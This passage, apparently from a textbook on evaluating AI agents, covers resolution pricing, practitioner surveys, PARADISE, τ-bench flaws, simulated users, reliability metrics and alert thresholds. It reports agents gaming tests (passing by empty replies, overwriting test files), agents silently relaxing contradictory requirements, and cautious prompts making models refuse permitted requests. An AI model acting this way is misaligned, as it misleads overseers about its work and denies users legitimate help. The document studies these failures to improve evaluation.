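Salesforce argues that with this kind of pricing, it earns money only when its agent works. That is an improvement on paying for every conversation. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists both options at $2, so the airline's 100 conversations would cost $200 under the older pricing and $150 under the new pricing.

But the vendor's interests match the operator's only as far as the definition of success matches what the operator wants. Of that $150, $30 comes from the 15 passengers who left with their problem unsolved and never came back. Salesforce earns nothing from the 15 who asked for a human. A vendor paid this way would gain by making the staff harder to reach, as in the removed-button example of causal failure. There is no evidence here that any of these vendors does this, and an operator would probably notice if the button vanished. Smaller changes, such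 as an extra question before each handoff, would be harder to spot.

Bill Staikos, a consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, asked who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy. Constellation Research, in *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, predicted "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

Raje told Martin that Salesforce chose fixed rules to minimise such disputes, and that it can supply session counts and full transcripts to show it applied them correctly. The measure passes the test from *Setting and Measuring Goals*, because an independent party could recompute the number. But the auditor would confirm only that the customer went quiet. Zendesk's judge measures something more relevant, whether the agent solved the problem, but an operator can't easily recompute its verdicts without the same model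 and instructions. A vendor choosing between these rules must give up some auditability or some relevance.

Intercom no longer charges only for resolutions. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), its chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, explained that customers were using Fin for billing disputes and subscription changes where policy required a human to confirm the result. Under the old rule, Intercom earned nothing if a human took part, even if Fin did most of the work. It now charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the operator designed to end in a handoff. In the example, this adds six charges to the 60 resolutions, for a total of $65.34.

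Curran is right that full automation isn't always appropriate, and the old price did reward Intercom for keeping people out. But the new unit, which Intercom calls an outcome, is a step score, because Intercom charges the fee when Fin carries out its instructions, whether or not the staff then solve the problem. Sher explains that Intercom bills for a handoff that follows instructions inside a procedure, but not for one that follows a general escalation rule, so the fee can depend on where the operator typed an instruction.

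A vendor can also change a success rate by changing which conversations it counts, without redefining success. Until mid-2026, Fin's resolution rate was the number of resolved conversations divided by the number in which Fin was active. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher announced that Intercom would stop counting conversations that Fin never had the opportunity to answer, for example because the operator's rules sent that topic straight to staff. Sher gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations, where Fin is active in 750, has a chance to answer 500 and resolves 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33 to 50 per cent, while the automation rate, which is resolutions divided by all conversations, stays at 25 per cent.

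The new rate is a fairer measure of how well Fin answers the questions it gets, but it is a worse target because the company can raise it by giving Fin less to do. Suppose the company finds 100 hard conversations on one topic, of which Fin resolves only 20, and sends that topic directly to staff. Fin now resolves 230 out of 400 conversations, so its resolution rate rises again, to 57.5 per cent, while the automation rate falls to 23 per cent. The change may well be good for customers, but an operator that watches only one of the two rates could wrongly conclude that Fin had become better or worse at answering questions.

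Intercom and Salesforce define success differently, so their advertised resolution rates don't show which agent helps more people. Intercom reported an average rate of 67 per cent in March 2026, before it changed the denominator. Salesforce reported that its agent had resolved 70 per cent of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site.

### Return visits to ChatGPT

A general-purpose assistant has no list of permitted bookings to check against, and its users have many different purposes. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes what the company wants from such a product. OpenAI published it in August, about three months after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

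OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of ChatGPT's success. It wrote that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. It argued that its goals align with its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them.

The purpose is to help users do what they came to do, and return visits are a proxy for that. Return visits are already in the logs, but the logs usually don't show whether users succeeded, because they send the letter, cook the dinner or argue with the landlord after closing the window.

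Return visits are still better evidence of benefit than minutes of use, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people come back only if they expect to gain something, however little. But users of an agreeable assistant that gives bad advice may expect more than they get, and someone whose problem ChatGPT solves permanently may have less reason to return.

It is unclear from OpenAI's wording which aim takes priority when the two conflict. A survey could measure the first aim more closely by asking a random sample of users, a week later, whether they had achieved what they came for. Even then, a user who wanted praise for a bad plan might truthfully answer yes.

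### What teams say they count

Most agents have neither a per-resolution contract nor a public statement of aims. To find out how developers judge their agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot.

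Those agents had fairly modest goal specifications. About half ran on prompts of fewer than 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, while about an eighth had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. The interviews suggest that the long prompts grow over time as teams add exceptions, policies and guardrails. 79 per cent of teams drafted prompts by hand, sometimes with help from a language model, and only 9 per cent used software that searches for a better-scoring prompt. In 14 of the 20 interview cases, the team did not train the underlying model further.

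This suggests that most teams in 2025 were putting quite limited optimisation pressure on their measures, which matters for the theory of proxies. A person who rewrites a prompt after reading some complaints is unlikely to find the strange, high-scoring behaviour that an automated search might.

The teams mostly wanted to save labour. Asked why they built the agent, 80 per cent cited productivity and 72 per cent cited fewer hours of human work, while only 12 per cent cited reducing risk. Pan and colleagues connect this with ease of measurement. A team can time a task with and without the agent, but a reduction in risk may take a long time to show up. This is plausible, though the survey asked why teams built agents, not why they chose their measures. Perhaps firms would want cheaper work more than safer work even if both were equally easy to measure.

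Even measuring time saved requires a comparison. Only 39 per cent of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the job, and another 26 per cent said that no meaningful baseline existed. One reason, according to the interviews, is that the old process was often a mixture of staff, documents and several pieces of software, and nobody had a clear measure of how well it had worked. One human-resources agent, for example, replaced such a workflow. Some of the claimed productivity gains must therefore rest on people's impressions of how long the work used to take.

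Formal tests were even rarer. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, in which users get one of two versions at random, or on user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five teams, four assembled a benchmark from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one built it from scratch with expert labels. Teams usually started with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then added real interactions after experts had reviewed them.

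Human review was the most common method of checking in the survey, used by 74 per cent of respondents, followed by LLM judges at 52 per cent and fixed rules at 42 per cent. But only 31 respondents answered that question, so 74 per cent is 23 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample of developers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for human review would be about 57 to 86 per cent.

Pan and colleagues did not sample teams at random. They began with teams in their own professional network and found more from there. They advertised the survey, in which every question was optional, on social media and at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The 86 would not include a team that had abandoned its agent, so the results describe how teams measure projects that survived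 and can't show whether better measurement helped those projects survive. The researchers did not audit the systems. They offer the study as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, and warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Models have also improved a great deal since November 2025, and teams may now let agents run for longer without review.

### An insurance agent whose results arrive late

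One of the interviewed teams had built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. In a fixed sequence, the agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. The team learns that something went wrong only from its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delayed approval, whereas a programmer can test code within seconds.

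A hypothetical example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a clinician takes 40 minutes to prepare a request alone, or 10 minutes to check one the agent has drafted. The team can report a saving of 30 minutes per request on the first day. Three weeks later, the insurers' decisions begin to arrive, and there is one more failure per ten requests than before. If each failure takes three hours to appeal, that adds an average of 18 minutes per request and cuts the true saving to 12 minutes. With one extra failure per six requests, the saving disappears, even without counting the time patients spend waiting.

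By then, the team may have changed the prompt three times. The refusals concern a version that no longer exists, and it isn't obvious which change, if any, fixed the fault. The team could leave each version unchanged until its results arrive, but then it could make only a few improvements a year.

In practice, the team uses a stand-in for the missing results. An LLM judge scores its confidence in each response, and the team sends experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, nobody would look at the cases where the judge was confidently wrong. The sample may need to be large. If the judge is confident about 800 responses, 24 of them are faulty and experts check a random 40, they have a nearly 30 per cent chance of finding no faults.

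An expert reviewer can see that a request is incomplete or misstates the patient's coverage, but can only predict what the insurer will decide. The team should therefore compare its reviewers' verdicts with the insurers' eventual decisions to find out how well the verdicts predict them.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A smaller survey suggests that many companies couldn't tell whether a change to their agent had improved it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine relied on inspecting a small set of trusted examples by hand, and only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

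Seventeen companies (63 per cent) reported low confidence that a new version was better after each model update or prompt change, and two reported no confidence. Seven were highly confident. This is more worrying than the lack of formal benchmarks, because a company can manage without a benchmark if it has another reliable way to compare versions, and most of these companies thought they had none.

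The 27 respondents were among 50 companies invited through their affiliation with a start-up accelerator, so they were probably younger and smaller than a typical airline or bank. Eight were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot. Companies that struggled with evaluation may also have been keener to answer. Each company accounts for 3.7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 63 per cent figure would run from about 44 to 78 per cent even if the companies had been sampled at random.

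Lu and colleagues also worked with seven companies to turn their real requirements into 94 test tasks, spending about a month on each company and meeting at least weekly. One company, which handles clinical-trial data, first said it needed an agent to convert Word documents into a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the agent also had to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints between them. The experts had left these requirements out because they found them obvious, which helps explain why criteria are so often missing.

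The companies often had no written answer key either, so the researchers took one from past business decisions. In one recruitment task, the agent reads 24 CVs and picks exactly six people to interview. Its F1 score combines the share of its picks that were on the company's real shortlist with the share of that shortlist that it found. If the shortlist also has six names, the pass mark of 0.6 means matching at least four of them, while random picks would match 1.5 on average. The score is exact and easy to recompute, but it measures agreement with the recruiters, so an agent loses points for picking a strong candidate they overlooked.

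In the procurement tasks, when a company's requirements contradicted each other, most of the agents' responses relaxed one without saying so and offered a "best effort" solution. An operator that counted completed tasks would score this as a success and might then buy the wrong equipment. The better response was to report that no purchase could meet all the requirements.

On the full set of tasks, the best combination was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model running in its Claude Code software, which scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex software. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the 11-point gap is still a good reason for an operator to test the whole product it intends to deploy rather than rely on a published score for the underlying model.

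As the agents improved during the project, several of the companies raised the agreed standards, and Lu and colleagues had to revise the scoring. After such a change, a company's score can fall even though its agent has improved. To tell whether the agent or the standard has changed, the company has to keep some old outputs and regrade them under the new rules.

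## Scripted tests of conversational agents

A scripted test gives the agent a case written in advance and checks the result against an answer key. For the wedding guest from Lisbon, the key could require a free seat on Friday. The airline's live end-state check accepted her refund because its records didn't show why she was flying. But someone has to write the key correctly, and a person or a program has to play the passenger.

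### PARADISE: success, cost and a weight for each

By the 1990s, researchers were testing spoken timetable services with set tasks. One common method compared an agent's replies with a list of acceptable answers, which tied the test to one way of running the conversation. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a more general method, starting from an earlier comparison of two Italian train-timetable agents. Agent A asked the user to confirm what it heard before going on, while Agent B included what it heard in its next question. Agent A completed more requests correctly but took about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way of deciding whether accuracy or speed mattered more.

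The PARADISE method first describes the task as a table of attributes and values, with no mention of how the conversation should go:

| Attribute | Who needs to learn it | Correct value in the sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Agent | Torino |
| Arrival city | Agent | Milano |
| Part of the day | Agent | Evening |
| Departure time | User | 8 p.m. |

In the two sample dialogues, both agents end with all four values right. A needs 23 utterances and B needs 10.

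The next step measures success over many conversations with the kappa coefficient, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 conversations with each agent, for a total of 400 values per agent. Agent A gets 318 right and agent B gets 236, so P(A) is 0.795 for agent A and 0.59 for agent B. With P(E) at 0.079, kappa is 0.777 for agent A and 0.555 for agent B.

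The correction for chance allows a rough comparison between easy and hard tasks, since an agent that guesses between morning and evening will be right half the time. But the comparison depends on how the tester defines chance. Walker and colleagues pooled all the attributes, which treats mistaking "Milano" for "morning" as a possible error and makes chance agreement look rare. For the departure city alone, chance agreement, P(E), is 0.265 and A's kappa is 0.70.

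The third step counts costs, such as utterances or "repairs" (utterances that correct a misunderstanding). A now has the higher success score but B has lower costs, so the tester can't rank them without deciding how many repairs a correct answer is worth. PARADISE bases this trade-off on users' satisfaction ratings. It converts each measure to standard deviations from its mean, written N(), and uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings.

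Walker and colleagues illustrated this with 16 imaginary users:

| Average | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction (ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression gives

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs).

The number of utterances drops out because it almost duplicates the number of repairs. A's average performance is −0.44 and B's is 0.44, so B ranks first, but with so few users the difference is not statistically significant (p < 0.07).

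The ranking depends heavily on the weights. A's users are on average 0.24 standard deviations above the mean on kappa and 0.69 above it on repairs, so A would rank higher if kappa had more than about 2.8 times the weight of repairs. The ratio fitted to users' ratings is about 0.5, but an operator whose system's mistakes put people on the wrong train might reasonably choose one above 2.8.

### What satisfaction leaves out

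Litman and Pan (1999), in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, fitted the weights to real conversations with TOOT, a telephone service for American train times. Twenty AT&T summer employees each carried out four set tasks. Half of them could tell TOOT to change its style, for example to ask one specific question at a time. Those users found the right train in 80 per cent of their conversations, against 55 per cent for the rest, and they were more satisfied. Across all 80 conversations, the best fit was

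Satisfaction = 0.45 N(speech recognition) + 0.33 N(task success) − 0.14 N(elapsed time).

Litman and Pan concluded that speed mattered less than many in the field assumed. This seems right for TOOT, but the weights partly reflect the questionnaire. Satisfaction was the sum of eight answers, including one about whether the system had understood the user and two about pace and slow replies. None was about whether the train time was correct. The equation accounts for only 55 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

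The weights also depend on the sample. A factor that hardly varies among the tested conversations will get a small weight, however important it is. Recognition varied a lot in TOOT, but it would have no weight in a typed chat where every word is received correctly. Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights to other agents or tasks.

A more basic objection is that satisfaction is a proxy. Regression on satisfaction can only give weight to things that users notice, and the wedding guest left five stars because she didn't know about the free seat. Walker and colleagues suggested that once the weights are known, testers can predict satisfaction without asking users. An operator that tuned its agent to the prediction would be optimising a proxy for a proxy. The same regression would work with a better measure than satisfaction, such as whether the passenger later had to buy another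 ticket.

PARADISE also counts all correct answers as equally good. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that an agent gets no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a local one, or for offering useful unrequested information. The agent in the wedding episode failed to make that kind of offer.

### τ-bench: checking the records

τ-bench (tau-bench) doesn't use satisfaction at all. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024, with tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the user from private instructions, which makes it a user simulator. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a mock database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the user a particular fact.

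In one airline task, the user wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles or, if that change isn't possible, to cancel and rebook. The user has a basic economy ticket booked less than 24 hours ago. The policy forbids changes to such tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the first request and carry out the second. An agent that explains the policy well but doesn't cancel the ticket fails the task.

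A scripted test is much stricter than counting a customer's silence or an LLM judge's approval as success, and anyone can rerun it. It measures compliance with the written policy, so an agent can get full marks for enforcing a bad policy. It also gives every task equal weight, although some tasks are more common than others in an operator's traffic. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of simple rebookings and 60 per cent of disputes. It scores 77.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, but if nine in ten real chats are simple rebookings and the rest are disputes, its expected success rate is 91.5 per cent.

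τ-bench also popularised a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Two agents with the same average can have very different values:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
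| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both agents help the same number of passengers, since each passenger makes one attempt. But the second is easier to manage because the airline can find the tasks it fails and send those to staff, whereas the first might fail any passenger.

### Passing by doing nothing

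In some τ-bench tasks, the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could pass 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks by returning empty responses. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model had scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks. A few more tasks required the agent to include text from the database in its reply, but the grader only checked that the text appeared somewhere, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

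These results came from applying the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if only an agent with the ability being tested can solve it, and an outcome is valid if a pass shows that the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100 per cent by overwriting the test files. Benchmark errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because the websites had changed.

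Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 (38 per cent) need no change to the database. An agent that looked up the ticket, read the rule and refused earned its pass on one of these tasks, but the total score doesn't separate these passes from unearned ones. If an agent passes 30 tasks, including all 19 that need no change, it has completed only 11 of the 31 that need action, or 35 per cent. If it passes 30 but only five of the 19, it has completed 25 of the 31, or 81 per cent.

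An operator should report scores separately for tasks that require an action and tasks that require none, along with the score of an agent that does nothing. The operator can also write the tasks in pairs, one with a refundable ticket and one with a non-refundable ticket, and count a success only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then fail every pair. These precautions matter even more in tests of waiting and alerting, where doing nothing is the right action at most moments.

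### Repairs to the answer key

Wrong answer keys were common too. An audit connected with *SABER* (2025), a study of why agents fail, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard built on the remaining 26, lists the kinds of error. Some keys had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it. Other tasks were ambiguous or referred to past dates.

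Nearly half the tasks had errors, so small differences between agents on the old airline leaderboard meant very little. Chance also makes small differences unreliable. In one run through the airline tasks of the benchmark's second version, using Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58 per cent. The standard error was 7.1 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 72 per cent.

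Sierra has since released two new versions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the user also has tools. For example, the agent may need to ask the user to turn off airplane mode, and the simulated phone responds. A program assembles these tasks from small faults with known remedies. It then checks that the complete remedy fixes the phone and that the problem remains until every step is done, so an agent can't pass these tasks by doing nothing.

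Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice calls and a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. It also corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading in the older tasks. The software vendor Future AGI reports more than 75 task fixes. Sierra's announcement doesn't say how an agent that does nothing would score on the corrected airline tasks, so anyone using them should measure this.

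Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a fairly easy way to test a grader. For each τ²-bench task, they gave the official grader an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. They also checked that the grader accepted a reference solution. If the grader passed a run they knew to be wrong, they treated that as a defect in the grader. An airline could do the same with its own tests. Deleting the last change is a particularly good check because the transcript still contains the agent's statement that the booking is cancelled.

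### The simulated user

A language model playing the user also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both user and agent. They found user errors in 47 per cent of the airline conversations, 40 per cent of the shop conversations and 16 per cent of the phone-support conversations. Most of these errors were harmless, but in 13 per cent of the airline conversations the simulated user made the task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicted its instructions. These failures are counted as the agent's. The rate for phone support was lower, at 6 per cent, probably because the simulated phone limits what the user can do and report.

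*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters. The study ran the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through 375 tasks with each of seven models playing the user. "Fidelity" in the table is the share of conversations in which the simulated user obeyed all its instructions, according to an LLM judge. Both figures are averages over four domains.

| Model playing the user | Agent's score | User's fidelity |
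|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The agent's score ranges from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator, so two vendors could honestly publish scores 15 points apart for the same agent. On the shop tasks alone, it ranges from 0.588 to 0.886. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator, so the top three rows are too close to rank, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows.

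A simulated user that breaks its instructions doesn't always lower the agent's score. When Qwen played the user, it broke its instructions in nearly two-fifths of conversations, and the agent still did well. The most common fault was giving information too early. The simulator was supposed to wait for the agent's questions, but in one phone-support task it opened by volunteering a name and phone number. Early disclosure changed the agent's pass rate by only about four percentage points on average. When the simulator instead departed from the user's goal, for example by accepting an outcome its instructions ruled out, the pass rate fell by about 52 points.

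The test becomes easier when the simulated user discloses information too early, but the score doesn't reflect this. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user had said too much. In a test based on the wedding episode, if the simulator opened with "I have to be in Oslo by noon on Saturday", the agent wouldn't have to ask about the deadline, which real passengers often won't think to mention. Overall, 24.4 per cent of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulated user had broken its instructions.

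The fidelity figures are less reliable than the agent's scores. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, and one author checked a small sample. For phone support, Jain and Sandhu could also check mechanically whether the simulated user had taken the required actions. It had failed to do so in 54 conversations, and Claude had passed it on every criterion in 23 of them. Even a simulator that follows its script faithfully may not behave like a real user, such as a tired passenger at an airport.

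An operator comparing versions of an agent should test them all with the same simulator, and preferably repeat the comparison with one or two others. If the ranking changes with the simulator, the difference between versions is too unreliable to act on.

In the same experiment, with Gemini 3.5 Flash simulating the user, GPT-5.5 completed 96.5 per cent of the phone-support tasks, 88.6 per cent of the shop tasks, 88 per cent of the airline tasks and 45.4 per cent of the banking tasks. When Sierra introduced the banking tasks, its best result was about 25 per cent, with GPT-5.2. Giving that model exactly the documents it needed raised the figure to only 40 per cent, so the difficulty lay both in finding the right documents and in working out which actions they called for and in what order.

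### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate of 90 per cent does not show which tasks fail, how badly they fail, or whether the agent gives any warning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve further measures in four groups, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering.

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions and resource use across attempts.

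Robustness is an agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate. Rabanser and colleagues altered the conditions by rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making some tool calls fail. An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 per cent after rewording scores 0.75.

Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. The main measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.67 if it always claims 90 per cent confidence and 0.76 if it always claims 60 per cent. The lower claim is more accurate on average, but neither helps in deciding which bookings to check, because the agent is equally confident about all of them. A separate measure therefore tests whether confidence is higher for successes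 than for failures.

The score for the last group, safety, is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. The safety score can still hide one, because it is 0.95 both for minor breaches (severity 0.25) in 20 per cent of tasks and for grave ones (severity 1) in 5 per cent. An operator should therefore look at the number of grave breaches directly.

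Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for general assistants, and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA. Even recent models often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Most coped well with failed tool calls, but some still did worse when the request was reworded. The most common rule breach on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

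The 26 tasks are too few to rank the newest models finely, and an LLM judge decided what counted as a breach. Rabanser and colleagues also tested each model with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. But the general finding of inconsistency doesn't depend on the judge, since it comes from repeated runs against a fixed key. The agents' confidence matched their results better on the 26 tasks than on the full 50, presumably because confident agents had lost marks for correct work on tasks with bad keys.

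They suggest that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time can be a good assistant to airline staff, who will check its drafts. If it issues refunds by itself, nobody catches its mistakes before they affect passengers.

### Asking and declining

An agent that is unsure can guess, ask, or decline and hand over to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that completion rates push agents towards guessing. Under most scoring rules, a wrong action and a justified pause both score zero. A guess that is right with probability q scores q on average, so guessing scores higher than declining even when q is only one per cent.

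The remedy is to subtract points for wrong actions. If a wrong action loses L points, an agent with probability q of being right gains an average of q − (1 − q)L by guessing, which is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the agent should act only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. To choose L, the operator must decide how much worse a mistaken cancellation is than a call to staff.

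The argument that tests discourage caution is stronger for declining than for asking. In τ-bench, the simulated user answers questions, and the agent isn't penalized for asking unless it reaches a limit on conversation length. A wrong guess usually leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's examples include WebArena, a test of web browsing, where extra checks can use up the allowed steps. Measures used in deployment can also discourage caution, since a handoff lowers containment and a question makes the chat longer.

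τ-bench has the opposite fault as well, because it rewards silence on the tasks that call for a refusal. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pair of rates to replace the single score. The safety rate is the share of hazardous cases in which the agent stops, and the usability rate is the share of safe cases in which it goes ahead. Each safe case is a hazardous one with the missing detail or permission supplied. An agent that refuses everything gets 100 per cent on the first rate and zero on the second.

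They tried this on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios in personnel administration and server management. They ran each agent with no special rule, then with an instruction in the prompt to pause when something was missing, and finally with separate software that checked each action before it ran. Three of the seven models show how differently this can go, with the safety rate first in each cell and the usability rate second:

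| Model | No special rule | Instruction in the prompt | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

With the cautious instruction in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe requests the user had explicitly permitted, down from 19 without it. A test of only hazardous cases would have shown a large improvement. GPT-5.4-mini improved on both safe and hazardous cases with the same kind of instruction, so an operator can't predict the effect of a cautious prompt without testing it on the model it uses.

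This is a small, early test. Each safe case accounts for more than four percentage points, and the 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 144 separate scenarios would. The separate check also used a second language model to judge whether the user had given permission, and an operator would have to pay for and test that model too.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to ask for clarification in some tasks. Of its 201 tasks, 45 are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, and the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as an unauthorised action, even if it is the one the user meant. This sensibly penalises lucky guesses. It would also penalise the procurement agents in *AlphaEval*, which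 relaxed contradictory requirements without saying so and went ahead. But the tester has to decide in advance which requests are ambiguous, and an answer key that marks too many as ambiguous will produce an agent that asks users to confirm things they have already said.

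## Decision analysis and scripted tests of monitoring agents

The penalty rule for guessing also applies to alerts. Whether to send one depends on how likely the event is and how much worse it is to miss an event than to interrupt the user needlessly.

### When an alert is worth sending

Suppose the mailbox agent estimates that a new message is urgent with probability p. A false alarm costs the user F, a missed event costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. Sending an alert then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which gives

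p > F/(F + M).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a missed event is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). Here are the thresholds for three users, with invented costs in minutes of the user's time:

| What the user is doing | F | M | Alert if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine mail | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Giving a presentation | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Waiting for an operation date | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

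If a message has a 10 per cent chance of being urgent, the agent should alert the mail sorter and the patient but not the presenter. The instruction "Alert me if anything urgent comes in" doesn't specify F or M. An agent that alerts only when a message is probably urgent has a threshold of 50 per cent, which suits someone for whom missing the hospital's message is no worse than one needless alert.

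The formula also works when correct decisions carry some loss. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) assigns a separate value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. The formula still holds if F is the loss from acting rather than not acting when the user doesn't want action, and M is the loss from not acting rather than acting when the user does. If a correct alert is also a nuisance, M is smaller.

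Horvitz used this analysis in LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, open the calendar or ask first. Suppose the loss is 10 for opening the calendar needlessly or failing to open it when wanted, 1 for asking a user who has no such plan, and 2 for asking a user who does. The average loss is then 10p for doing nothing, 1 + p for asking, and 10(1 − p) for opening the calendar. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 11 per cent, ask when it is between 11 and 82 per cent, and open the calendar when it is higher. For the mailbox agent, a question would interrupt the user as much as an alert, but a silent badge on the mail icon could serve as the middle option.

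LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly. Few people could say how many minutes they lose to a false alarm. It is probably easier to ask how many false alarms they would accept for each real one. An answer of 19 implies a threshold of 5 per cent.

The rule also works only if p is accurate. If an agent gives messages a 10 per cent chance of being urgent but only one in a hundred of them is, the mail sorter will get far too many alerts, even with the right threshold.

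### The cost of interrupting someone

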